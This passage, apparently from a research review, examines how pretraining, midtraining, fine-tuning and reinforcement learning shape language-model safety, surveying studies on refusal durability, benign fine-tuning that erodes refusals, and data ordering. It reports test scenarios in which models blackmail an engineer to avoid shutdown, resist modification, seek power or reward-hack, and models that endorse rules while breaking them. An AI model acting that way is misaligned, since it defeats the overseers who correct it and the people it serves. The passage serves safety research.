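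Three models began receiving this data after 0%, 20% or 60% of their pretraining, and a fourth never received it. Before receiving it, each model trained only on safe text. After pretraining, all four had the same instruction tuning, which included some refusals, followed by one pass through GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with no safety content.

The researchers generated answers in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token from the ten most likely. SafeBeam keeps ten candidate answers going at once and discards the half most likely to produce the warning tag next. The best time to start depended on which method they used:

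| Stage or test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Attack text optimised against each model | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The paper plots its attack success rates but doesn't list them. The chart's scale runs to about 35% for the base models, 6% after instruction tuning and 60% after the maths problems. One pass of harmless maths training therefore seems to have undone most of the protection in the weakest models, and the start time made the clearest difference here.

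Sam and colleagues conclude that starting earlier is generally better, but the table doesn't support that as a rule. An earlier start also means more safety data. The 0% model was trained on the mixture containing it for all 600 billion tokens, the 20% model for 480 billion and the 60% model for 240 billion. Longer exposure could explain the SafeBeam results, since a model trained on more examples of the warning tag should predict it better. But it can't explain why the 20% model, which was trained on less safety data, beat the 0% model under ordinary sampling. The researchers suggest that training on general, safe text first may make the later safety training more durable. The difference could also be due to chance. The spread they report for ordinary sampling comes from drawing answers repeatedly, and results from a second pretraining run might differ by more.

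A simple classifier, trained to tell safe from harmful text using each model's internal activations, worked best on the models that had received safety data from the start, especially when the data included the warning tag. Yet those models weren't the safest under ordinary sampling. Apparently, a starting model's activations can separate safe from harmful text more clearly without the model refusing harmful requests more often.

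Identical instruction tuning produced models that differed in safety, which lends some support to the prior view. However, the test requests were for kinds of harmful help that refusal data usually covers, so the experiment provides little evidence about untrained hazards.

### Equal scores that hide different histories

The effect of a model's starting point may not be visible when fine-tuning ends. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages: pretraining on general web text, post-training on a target subject such as music, and further fine-tuning on something unrelated such as chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed part of the music data into pretraining.

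Most of these models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. The music dataset had 30, 150 or 300 million tokens, so even the largest version made up about 3% of the pretraining text. In the second stage, the researchers trained each model until its loss on unseen music text stopped improving. By then the models were almost equally good at music, whether or not their pretraining had included music data. After the chemistry stage, however, the models with more music data in pretraining had forgotten less.

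Those models had also trained on more music data in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second version in which every model trained on the dataset exactly once, split between pretraining and post-training. Moving data into pretraining made a model worse at music immediately after post-training but better at it after the chemistry stage. They conclude that lasting performance is best when some of the music data is in pretraining and some is in post-training.

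The effect was less consistent in models with a billion parameters. Early exposure helped with music and with Tulu 3, a modern mixture of instruction data that includes some safety examples. With FLAN, an older instruction dataset, it did not noticeably improve the trade-off between remembering the old data and learning the new. The researchers also examined OLMo-2-7B, a public model whose pretraining they could not change. They used the base model's loss on each fine-tuning example to estimate how familiar the example already was. When they trained the finished model on chemistry, it forgot familiar examples about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones that it had learned equally well.

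All of this concerns loss on text, and nobody has shown that refusals of untrained hazards behave the same way. If they do, two models that both refuse 99% of weapons requests could differ greatly in how much of their refusal behavior survives a customer's fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues similarly found that models with equal safety scores relearned safe answers at different speeds.

Feng and colleagues compared their training recipes at several points in the third stage, beginning at 6% of its token budget. The ranking of the recipes was in place very early and held to the end. The early steps of that stage therefore predicted the final result, even though the recipes differed only in what happened before the stage began.

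### Teaching values in advance

Li and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* changes the starting point for alignment fine-tuning by first training the pretrained model on synthetic documents about its Model Spec, the developer's written account of how it should behave. These documents include internal memos, research reports and blog posts, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. The method is based on the idea that examples of good behaviour show a model what to do but not why, so it may learn a pattern that fails in new situations. A model that has trained on explanations of why human oversight matters has a basis for connecting a refusal about weapons with a request to disable monitoring.

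Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises the result as a change in how models generalise from later alignment training. This supports the prior view only if "prior" means the model's state when fine-tuning begins. It counts against the stronger claim that general pretraining has already fixed the outcome, because a stage added after pretraining could still change it.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested whether such material works better if the model sees it earlier. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and the use of power. Another model then commented on about 10% of the pretraining documents in light of the constitution, writing first-person reflections that averaged 53 tokens and made up only about 0.55% of the training text.

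The main experiment used 3-billion-parameter models pretrained on 500 billion tokens. The token-zero model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, the midtraining model was trained on the same reflections only in a final stage, and a standard model was never trained on them. Minder and colleagues gave the first two models the same amount of safety data, which Sam and colleagues had not done. All the models were then fine-tuned on the same 300,000 conversations, a tenth of them about safety, with answers that expressed the constitution's values.

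A set of two-option moral dilemmas for an AI system, involving risks such as deception and power-seeking, came closest to testing untrained hazards. Training never targeted these scenarios. The token-zero model chose the risky option 18.2 percentage points less often than the standard model and about 19 points less often than the midtraining model. The midtraining model did no better than the standard one.

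Early reflections didn't help with everything. The standard model chose the risky option least often on corrigibility failures, where an AI resists humans who want to modify it, which is a concern for developers worried about models evading oversight. On jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), the midtraining model matched or beat the token-zero model.

A smaller experiment, which trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, found almost no benefit on the dilemmas. The researchers see this difference as a sign that the benefit grows with scale. But they trained only one model per recipe at each scale, and their confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs. They also scored the dilemmas by the probability the model gave to each option, which may not match what it would do as an agent. A reader commenting on an earlier LessWrong post, also called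 *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, questioned whether the small models really differed in jailbreak resistance between the two timings. The researchers largely agreed, and the larger models later showed no token-zero advantage on that measure.

### Whether pretraining has a critical period

Minder and colleagues suggest that effects like these might resemble critical periods. In animals, a critical period is a time early in life when a lack of normal experience does lasting damage, as when an untreated cataract in infancy leaves a child with poor sight. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* found the equivalent in neural networks, where some deficits early in training did lasting damage.

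The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of early exposure, because the token-zero model received reflections throughout pretraining. Its advantage could have come from the first tenth of training, or from seeing the reflections alongside a much wider range of text. The learning rate could also explain the advantage, since it was at its peak for most of the token-zero model's pretraining but was falling to zero while the midtraining model saw its reflections. The experiment by Sam and colleagues has the same limitation, since none of their models received safety data only early in training.

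To test for a critical period, researchers would need one model trained on the reflections only in the first tenth of pretraining, and others trained on the same number only in a later tenth, all at the same learning rate. If the first model kept its advantage, early exposure would explain it. But a critical period during the 254,313 steps of pretraining would end long before safety fine-tuning began, so the result would support the prior view and give no special role to the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

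### How early steps can carry a decision they did not make

Minder and colleagues also tested the models before fine-tuning. At that point the token-zero model was barely distinguishable from the standard one:

| Measure | Token-zero model's advantage before fine-tuning | Advantage after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about following the constitution | 2.8 points | 11.5 points |
| Avoiding risky choices in dilemmas | 2.8 points | 18.2 points |

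The prompt format differed before and after fine-tuning, which may account for some of the change. Still, most of the visible difference between the models appeared during a stage when both received the same data. Testing them only during fine-tuning would have made it look as if fine-tuning had caused the difference.

A mathematical model from Feng and colleagues helps explain how this can happen. In their small linear network, the strength of each feature is the product of two weights, and training changes each weight in proportion to the other. A weak feature therefore grows slowly at first, and a feature of exactly zero strength never grows.

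A variation on their network applies the idea to refusals. Let feature A respond to serious damage of any kind and feature B only to weapons and drugs, with strengths $s_A$ and $s_B$. On a weapons request, both are active and the model's tendency to refuse is $s_A + s_B$, which training pushes towards 1. On a sabotage request, only A is active. If the two weights behind each feature start out equal, training on weapons and drugs gives

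$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = 2\,s_i\,(1 - s_A - s_B)$$

Both features grow by the same percentage at every moment, so the ratio between them never changes.

Suppose one model starts with $s_A = 0.010$ and $s_B = 0.001$, and another starts with these values reversed. The two models behave identically on weapons requests throughout training. On sabotage requests, their tendencies to refuse start at 0.010 and 0.001, a difference too small for an ordinary test to detect, and end at 0.909 and 0.091. This gap grows as weapons refusals rise, so if most of that rise happens in the first few hundred steps, most of the gap appears then too. Those steps enlarge the difference, but pretraining determined which model would end up refusing more. A test on sabotage requests at step 200 would therefore predict the final result well, even though the early steps did not cause it.

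### What the starting point leaves open

Supporters of the early-decision view can accept all of this and reply that a prior only narrows the options. Pretraining might make both a broad refusal rule and a narrow one easy to learn, while ruling out many stranger ones. The first steps of fine-tuning could then determine which of the two the model learns.

The linear example allows for this if the data changes. If fine-tuning starts with sabotage requests, only A can reduce the loss on them, so A gains on B. In the second model, where B starts ten times stronger, A catches up after about 1.2 units of time, compared with about 4.5 units to learn to refuse weapons requests almost perfectly. If B starts a thousand times stronger, A needs about 3.5 units, and if A starts at zero, it never catches up. On this account, the starting point determines how much training it takes to steer the model, and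 sometimes no amount is enough. But the example gives early data no special role. Sabotage requests at the end of the run would also strengthen A, so the early-decision view still needs a reason why later steps cannot have the same effect.

In the experiment by Minder and colleagues, the token-zero model showed the values that the reflections had made available only when the fine-tuning answers matched them. When they fine-tuned the model on the same prompts but with the original answers from the source datasets, its extra advantage on the dilemmas largely failed to appear. They call this match "persona binding". Fine-tuning could also bring out behavior from pretraining that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. When Minder and colleagues removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the token-zero model still cited the missing articles at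 21% of its usual rate on average, whereas the standard model never did.

The random seed can also affect the outcome, as it did for Juneja and colleagues' BERT models and for three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models. If the starting point alone determined the outcome, every seed would have given the same result. Neither experiment shows that the seed had its decisive effect in the first steps of fine-tuning.

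Pretraining also seems to settle some behaviours more than others. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from 0% to 60%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved sharply once any were included and changed little beyond 5%, while choices in the dilemmas hardly changed. A developer might therefore train a model to refuse familiar harmful requests and find that the same data has little effect on its behaviour in situations the data doesn't mention.

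We don't know when persona binding happens, because Minder and colleagues kept only the final checkpoint of each fine-tuning run. A run takes about 2,344 steps of 128 conversations each. The researchers have released their models and data, so others could repeat the fine-tuning of the token-zero model and switch from the matching answers to the original ones at step 200. If the model still avoided risky choices at the end, and a model trained in the reverse order did not, the early steps would have set a direction that pretraining had left open.

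## Whether later training can redirect the model

After safety fine-tuning, many models go through a long stage of reinforcement learning, and customers may then fine-tune them again. On the open-outcome view, either kind of training could change how a model handles untrained hazards, whatever it learned earlier. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each tested whether a model that starts out well aligned stays that way through reinforcement learning, and their results appear to conflict.

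### A lead that lasted and one that faded

Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small Claude model. They trained the first on ordinary conversations and tool use, with only a little safety data. They trained the second on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and then on the same material as the first. They also started the other two on the documents, but then used carefully written conversations, about avoiding harm for one and about the model's own values for the other.

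All four versions then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. During the run, the researchers tested how well the versions followed the constitution and how they responded to fictional dilemmas, such as whether to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They also ran an automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues report that the versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead on all of these tests throughout the run. The dilemmas come close to an untrained hazard because the constitution doesn't mention them directly. In a related experiment, training on constitutional documents and positive stories about AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

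OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which fictional AI systems choose to behave well, and another trained on as many documents in which they choose to behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. OpenAI then gave all three supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

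The documents still made a difference on multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of scenario. The copy with good examples scored best and the one with bad examples worst. The gap was smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook, which resembled the documents slightly less. The two copies scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. On the other two, the copy with good examples did better on a blackmail test, and the one with bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly in tests where they acted as agents.

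### Why the results might differ

The two experiments differed in almost every part of their design:

| | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the documents | Claude's constitution and character | Fictional AI systems facing a choice |
| Next stage | General chat and tool use, or conversations about harm or values | Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Harmless behaviour | Maths, coding and reasoning |
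| Comparison | A model without the documents | A model without documents, and one with the opposite documents |

The reinforcement learning is probably the most important difference. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged, and even the model trained without documents became better aligned during the run. The experiment therefore shows that a lead can survive training that pushes in the same direction, but it provides little evidence about training that pushes the other way. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating. They also note that reinforcement learning improved the models' recall of facts about the constitution but not their open-ended alignment scores, so a lead on those scores would have been easy to keep.

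OpenAI's rewards were unrelated to safety, yet the models' scores improved during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail. That improvement was larger than any effect of the documents. Under the rich-get-richer mechanism, a behaviour that is more common at the start gets more reinforcement. This would not preserve a difference in behaviour that the rewarded tasks never elicited.

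The content of the documents could also matter. Anthropic's described the character the model would later play, whereas OpenAI's described AI systems in general, and a model may not apply a story about some other AI to itself. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in a sabotage scenario a name other than Claude. Minder and colleagues' finding about persona binding suggests something similar, since values from pretraining emerged mainly when the fine-tuning answers expressed them. OpenAI's later training contained no such answers.

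The two studies conflict less when their comparisons are matched. Anthropic compared models trained with and without documents, and never trained one on documents about badly behaved AI. In OpenAI's chat tests, both copies trained on documents did at least as well as the copy trained on none. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more salient to the model, whichever choice the fictional AI made. If so, some of the advantage Anthropic found could have come from the topic of its documents rather than the values in them. The studies' most similar tests, on blackmail, both showed an advantage for documents about well-behaved AI.

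### A lead that changed hands

OpenAI took its documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, whose own models had different later training. Those models had supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples, followed by DPO. The safety examples were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. The tests were about an AI system deceiving people or seeking power, so the fine-tuning data largely left out those hazards.

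Before fine-tuning, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option on 9% of questions, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. After fine-tuning, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the figures were 9% and 34%, so the gap narrowed but remained large. However, about 2,800 documents had been based on each of these questions, all describing an AI that made the right choice. OpenAI also found a lasting difference on questions this close to the documents, so the two studies agree more than their main conclusions suggest.

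Later training can reverse an early ranking of models. Before fine-tuning, the model with bad examples chose the misaligned option on 51% of questions, which was worse than the ordinary model, but after identical fine-tuning it did better than the ordinary model. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

### How little conflicting data it takes

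An artificial experiment distinguishes between some of these explanations. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose ships for trading runs. A model could follow a fictional charter of rules or choose the cheapest ship. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens of documents describing dispatchers who followed the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

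When following the charter later conflicted with saving money, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases where the right answer was to break the charter and save money. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time. A model trained on documents about maximising profit was also easy to shift, though less so. Its preference for the cheapest ship fell from 92% to 46% when 2% of the examples favoured the charter.

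The way the loss works makes this less surprising. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on the ambiguous examples but only 0.10 on the conflicting ones. Each ambiguous example then adds 0.01 to the loss, and each conflicting one adds 2.3. If two in every hundred examples conflict, those two account for about 82% of the total loss, so they drive most of the learning. Later data can therefore redirect a model even when almost all of it is consistent with what the model learned earlier. Similarly, Bhatia and colleagues' preference datasets changed models' stances only when the answers expressed contrasting values.

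The training method also affected the charter's influence. The researchers trained Gemma-4-26B-A4B, another open model, on only ambiguous examples, and compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning itself contributed to OpenAI's result, although choosing ships is very different from maths and coding.

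When the models could reason first, they sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest ship anyway. The GLM model trained on 2% conflicting examples still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the one that wasn't. A developer who only asked these models about their values would have missed the change.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same gap between words and behaviour. They trained models on documents presenting reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system) as acceptable, hoping that learning to do it later would not make the models misbehave more broadly. The models spoke more favourably of reward hacking, but still became broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning taught them to do it. Calling the hacking acceptable during the reinforcement learning itself prevented this broader misalignment.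 Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can steer a model predictably when they add a new association, but have unpredictable effects when they have to override an old one.

### A formula for reversal

Huang and colleagues, who found that safety gains faded at the same rapid pace however long the safety training had lasted, offer a mathematical account of why. Let $S$ be the probability that a model gives a safe answer. In the simplest case, an answer is a single token. Write $\pi$ for the model's probabilities over all answers, $\pi^+$ for its probabilities among safe answers only, and $\pi^-$ for its probabilities among unsafe ones. If $p$ gives the share of each answer in the new training data, one small step of supervised fine-tuning changes $S$ by approximately

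$$\Delta S \approx \eta\,S(1-S)\,\big(F_{\text{drive}} + F_{\text{rebound}}\big)$$

$$F_{\text{drive}} = (\pi^+ - \pi^-)^\top K p, \qquad F_{\text{rebound}} = -(\pi^+ - \pi^-)^\top K \pi$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $K$ measures how much training on one answer affects another. The driving force depends on whether the new data looks more like the model's safe answers or its unsafe ones. The rebound force depends only on what the model already does. If each answer affects only itself, the rebound force becomes

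$$F_{\text{rebound}} = (1-S)\sum_i (\pi^-_i)^2 - S\sum_i (\pi^+_i)^2$$

The sums of squares measure how narrow each set of answers is. A model that always refuses in the same words has a sum of 1 for its safe answers, and one that divides its refusals evenly among ten wordings has a sum of 0.1.

Suppose two models each refuse 90% of harmful requests. One always refuses with the same sentence, and the other uses ten equally likely wordings. Both split the remaining 10% of their responses evenly among the same ten harmful answers. A customer then trains both models on those ten answers in equal proportion. The driving force is −0.1 for both models, but the rebound force is −0.89 for the model with one refusal and −0.08 for the model with ten. The totals are −0.99 and −0.18, so the first model initially loses its refusals 5.5 times as fast.

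Huang and colleagues built four safety datasets, ranging from one fixed refusal sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on the narrower datasets lost their safety faster when they were later trained on unsafe answers, even when the researchers compared them at equal safety rates. The same happened when the later training used ordinary instructions instead. This suggests that safety training may last longer if it uses varied answers rather than a stock refusal.

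The name "rebound" is slightly misleading, because the formula doesn't refer to the pretrained model. If the new data matches what the model already does, then $p = \pi$ and the two forces cancel, so the rebound force alone doesn't pull the model back to its starting point. It makes whatever the model does most often easier to train away, whether that behaviour is good or bad. In the experiments, misaligned models also recovered within a few steps of training on good answers.

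The account assumes that $K$ stays roughly stable, which is more plausible for short runs with small updates. The experiments used very low learning rates, and the researchers did not measure the two forces directly. They describe their results as consistent with the theory but say the theory may not hold at industrial scale.

### A direction that leads back

Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, propose that long early phases of training create dominant behaviours that pull the model back towards them, and that later alignment moves it only a short distance away. Harmless fine-tuning can then move it part of the way back.

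They used the model's training history to define a "reversion direction" in its activations. They measured how closely the changes during harmless fine-tuning followed this direction by taking the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine was already 0.43 after the first update. It reached 0.65 by step 20 and was also 0.65 at step 100, so the direction was in place almost from the start.

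All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for randomly chosen directions. That threshold is easy to exceed, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, while real changes in a network tend to concentrate in a few directions. An intervention provides stronger evidence. When the researchers blocked movement along the reversion direction, the cosine at step 100 fell to −0.21, and the rate of harmful answers was 8.5% instead of 19.0%. The model learned its new task almost as well as it did without the block.

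So movement in this direction caused some of the damage in their experiments, although they do not claim it is the only direction that matters for safety. The result concerns the first steps of a later fine-tuning run, not those of the original safety training. It suggests that a customer who wants to protect a model's refusals would have to act from the first update of that later run.

### What remains after refusals weaken

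A model that stops refusing harmful requests may no longer recognise them as harmful, or it may recognise them and answer anyway. To distinguish these cases, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight safety-trained chat models on harmless data, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

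For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it worked as well as before in all 138, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, the picture was different:

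| | Refusals weakened | Refusals held |
|---|---|---|
| Separation kept at the end of the request | 103% | 101% |
| Separation kept just before the answer | 38% | 87% |

These figures are medians, where 100% means that the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as widely as in the original model. The fine-tuned models apparently still represented a request as harmful, but by the start of the answer this representation was weaker than in the original model. The harmful and harmless requests came from different sources, which made them easier for the probe to separate. On requests from new sources, the models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer.

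The change inside the models came early. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, the separation just before the answer had fallen to 50% after 25 of the 200 steps, or 200 examples, and it finished at 45%. At step 25, compliance with harmful requests had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. Measuring behaviour alone would therefore have made the change look more gradual than it was. But these figures cover only runs in which refusals eventually weakened, so they don't show that a probe at step 25 could identify those runs in advance.

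Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change before the answer caused the loss of refusals. The fine-tuned models still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but this does not prove that the original safety training survived. Base models can already make this distinction, so the fine-tuned models may have kept it from pretraining.

### Erased, masked or quick to return

Later training can redirect a model's behaviour with a small amount of data and, in OpenAI's case, with data that has nothing to do with safety. This counts against any version of the early-decision view in which the first few hundred steps fix behaviour permanently. But a change in behaviour is compatible with three different outcomes for what the model learned earlier.

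None of these experiments shows that later training erased the effect of the documents, though it might have. OpenAI's chat and agent tests come closest, since the effect mostly disappeared there, but it still appeared in answers to the multiple-choice questions.

Later training might instead mask the earlier learning, so that it remains in the model but no longer controls the behaviour in question. The charter experiment is the clearest example, because the model still recited and endorsed rules that it had largely stopped following. Cao and colleagues' models are a weaker example, because the models may have been able to recognise harm before the safety training.

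Finally, the old behaviour may seem to be gone but return quickly when the model is trained on it again. Huang and colleagues found this when they compared models whose safety rates had fallen back to the original level. Their formula allows for it, because two models can have the same $S$ but different $\pi^+$. Suppose two models each refuse 10% of harmful requests. The first uses the refusal sentence it originally trained on for 90% of its refusals, while the second divides its refusals evenly among ten wordings. If both divide their harmful answers evenly among ten wordings and train on that sentence again, the first model's refusals initially recover about five times as fast.

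The earlier training also left a direct trace in the model. After later training had returned Gemma-2-2B's safety rate to its starting level, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to each token of the original safety data. In one set of runs, the geometric mean was 25% for a model that had never trained on this data, 32% for one that had trained on it for 128 steps, and 35% for one that had trained on it for 1,024. The first 128 steps therefore produced more than half of the increase, even though the increase had no visible effect on the safety rate. Models that had once been misaligned also became misaligned again faster, so this persistence can be dangerous.

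These traces concern the kinds of request that the models had trained on. To test whether a model's way of generalising to other kinds also survives, a researcher could take a model that refused sabotage requests without having trained on them, and remove its refusals with later training. The researcher could then teach refusal to both this model and a control that had never had safety training, using only requests about weapons and drugs. If the first model refused sabotage requests again but the control did not, later training would have masked the broad rule for refusing without erasing it.

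## Whether the order of the data changes the outcome

Two studies from 2026 show that training on the same examples in a different order can produce different models. In one, safety text protected a model's refusals only if it came last, but in the other, early exposure to rule-breaking examples left a weakness that cleaner data did not remove. Neither study scored its models on untrained hazards, so both offer only indirect evidence about the three views.

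### Safety text that had to come last

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu and colleagues made six copies of a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, taken after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source: web text, web text with a different filter, writing about norms and AI governance, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. They then gave all six the same supervised fine-tuning, which included some refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs about general helpfulness.

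After supervised fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests at similar rates, 89.5% for the web-text copy and 88.2% for the safety-text copy. DPO then reduced the web-text copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text copy's by 24.0. A gap also appeared when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on finding greatest common divisors. Both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but one copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points and the other's by 6.1.

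To test whether position mattered, the researchers ran an order-swap experiment with 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million of filtered web text. The table gives the percentage points of refusal that each model lost during DPO:

| Test of harmful requests | Safety text first | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| BeaverTails | 44.2 | 25.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 50.7 | 34.8 |

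When the safety text came first, the model lost about as much refusal as the copy trained only on web text, or more. The 500 million tokens of web text that followed had apparently cancelled the safety text's benefit.

"Last" here means last in pretraining. The model still went through 100,000 examples of supervised fine-tuning before the difference showed, so it was not just repeating what it had seen most recently. Within pretraining this is an effect of recent data, but for fine-tuning it is an effect of the starting point, which favours the prior view.

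DPO changed the safety-text copy's weights even though the copy kept its refusals. In a check with one seed, the weights of both copies moved almost exactly the same distance. By step 200 of 469, that distance was already about 99% of its final value, although distance alone doesn't show whether the direction changed afterwards.

The protection shrank as more pretraining came before the safety text. After 49 billion tokens, the extra 500 million amounted to about 1% of the model's previous training, and the protection was 9.1 points on the full set of test prompts. After 504 billion tokens it was 3.0 points, less than the variation between seeds, and after 4 trillion it was about 0.5 points. If the protection depends on that percentage, a developer with a 4-trillion-token model would need roughly 40 billion tokens of safety text to match the 9.1-point result.

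The safety-text copy also refused more borderline but harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on general ability. The two copies' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness when rated by a separate classifier, so the extra refusals did not clearly make the model safer.

### An early start that later data did not undo

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained tiny two-layer networks from scratch on two conflicting tasks, copying a string's first symbol and copying its last. Each sequence contained four short strings, each followed by the copied symbol, and the network had to work out which rule applied and use it on a fifth string.

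Some networks saw both tasks equally often throughout training. For others, one task made up 90% of the sequences at the start, and its share fell gradually to 50%. All 100 networks that started with the uneven mix learned to handle new sequences, compared with 22 of the 100 that had an even mix throughout.

The researchers then trained the successful networks to refuse one task while still doing the other. Networks with the staggered start rarely refused the wrong task, while those with the even mix often did early in this training, though their accuracy on it later recovered.

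The reason seems to be that the staggered networks used mostly separate components for each task, so refusal training could change one without affecting the other. When the researchers replaced the output of the second attention layer with its average, accuracy in the evenly trained networks fell to 52% on one task and 43% on the other. In the staggered networks, it fell to 2% on one task but stayed at 99% on the other.

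This experiment varied the balance of the data as well as its order. By the end, the staggered networks had seen about twice as many examples of one task as of the other. A constant mix of 85% and 15%, with no ordering, also worked in all five seeds and reduced the spillover. The effect seems to depend on the network learning one task before the other, and an uneven mixture can cause that by itself.

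A second experiment is a cleaner test of order. The researchers invented a language of short personal profiles with rules such as "anyone named Bob is a builder". They pretrained four-layer networks on sentences that followed the rules and sentences that broke them, then fine-tuned every network on rule-following sentences only. In one schedule the share of rule-breaking sentences rose from 5% to 80% during pretraining, and in another it fell from 80% to 5%, with the same total number of rule-breaking sentences in both.

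When the networks wrote freely after fine-tuning, almost none of their sentences broke a rule. But on prompts that triggered a particular rule, networks pretrained on a rising share of rule-breaking sentences followed the rules about as well as networks that had seen only 5% throughout. Networks pretrained on a falling share did as badly as those that had seen 80% throughout, despite the cleaner data later in pretraining.

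Before fine-tuning, the ranking was reversed, and the networks with the falling schedule broke fewer rules. A developer choosing between the two then would have picked the wrong one. Lu and colleagues' copies were similarly misleading because they looked alike until DPO.

This is some of the best evidence that early data has lasting effects, but it doesn't isolate the first few hundred steps. Pretraining took about 9,600 steps, so the first 300 were only 3% of the run, and the mixture changed gradually for most of that run. The networks also saw the same 1,200 sentences hundreds of times, and the test prompts covered rules they had trained on.

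Such effects may also weaken in larger models. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) sorted a fixed set of pretraining text by features such as the variety of its verbs. Sorting made training more stable in their smallest models, and reversing the order lost much of the gain in accuracy. The differences in stability were smaller at 410 million parameters. Bruijns and colleagues saw a hint of the same trend. Separate machinery was correlated with less spillover in two-layer networks (−0.70), but much more weakly in four-layer ones (−0.21).

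### How both results can be true

The two studies trained models at very different stages. Bruijns and colleagues started from random weights, so the first data shaped the network's mechanisms as they formed. They found that the first attention layer settled earliest, and that networks trained on the rising schedule relied on that layer more to follow the rules. Lu and colleagues took a model that had already learned a great deal and trained it on a small amount of additional text.

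The two experiments also differed in the data that came later. In the order-swap experiment, the early safety text was followed by web text with little safety content, so the model rarely needed what it had learned from the safety text. In the invented-language experiment, rule-following sentences appeared throughout training, and the network kept using whatever it had learned early on.

The two-feature network from the discussion of pretraining can produce both results. Feature A responds to serious damage of any kind, and feature B responds to the topics of weapons and drugs. Suppose both start at a strength of 0.01, and the developer trains on sabotage requests, which strengthens only A, until the model's tendency to refuse them reaches 0.99. When the developer then trains on weapons requests, A and B already add up to 1.00, so there is no loss left to reduce and B stays at 0.01.

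If the weapons requests come first instead, they strengthen both features equally, to 0.495 each. The sabotage requests then raise A to 0.99 and leave B at 0.495. If each batch is half weapons requests and half sabotage requests, A grows faster than B from the start, and B never exceeds 0.1.

| Order of the data | A at the end | B at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, then weapons | 0.99 | 0.01 |
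| Mixed throughout | close to 1 | below 0.1 |
| Weapons, then sabotage | 0.99 | 0.495 |

All three models refuse sabotage about equally. They differ on a harmless question about the history of gunpowder, which activates only B. The model trained on weapons first has a strong tendency to refuse it, and the model trained on sabotage first has almost none. The order of the data therefore changed how strongly the models tend to refuse harmless questions, but not how they treat sabotage.

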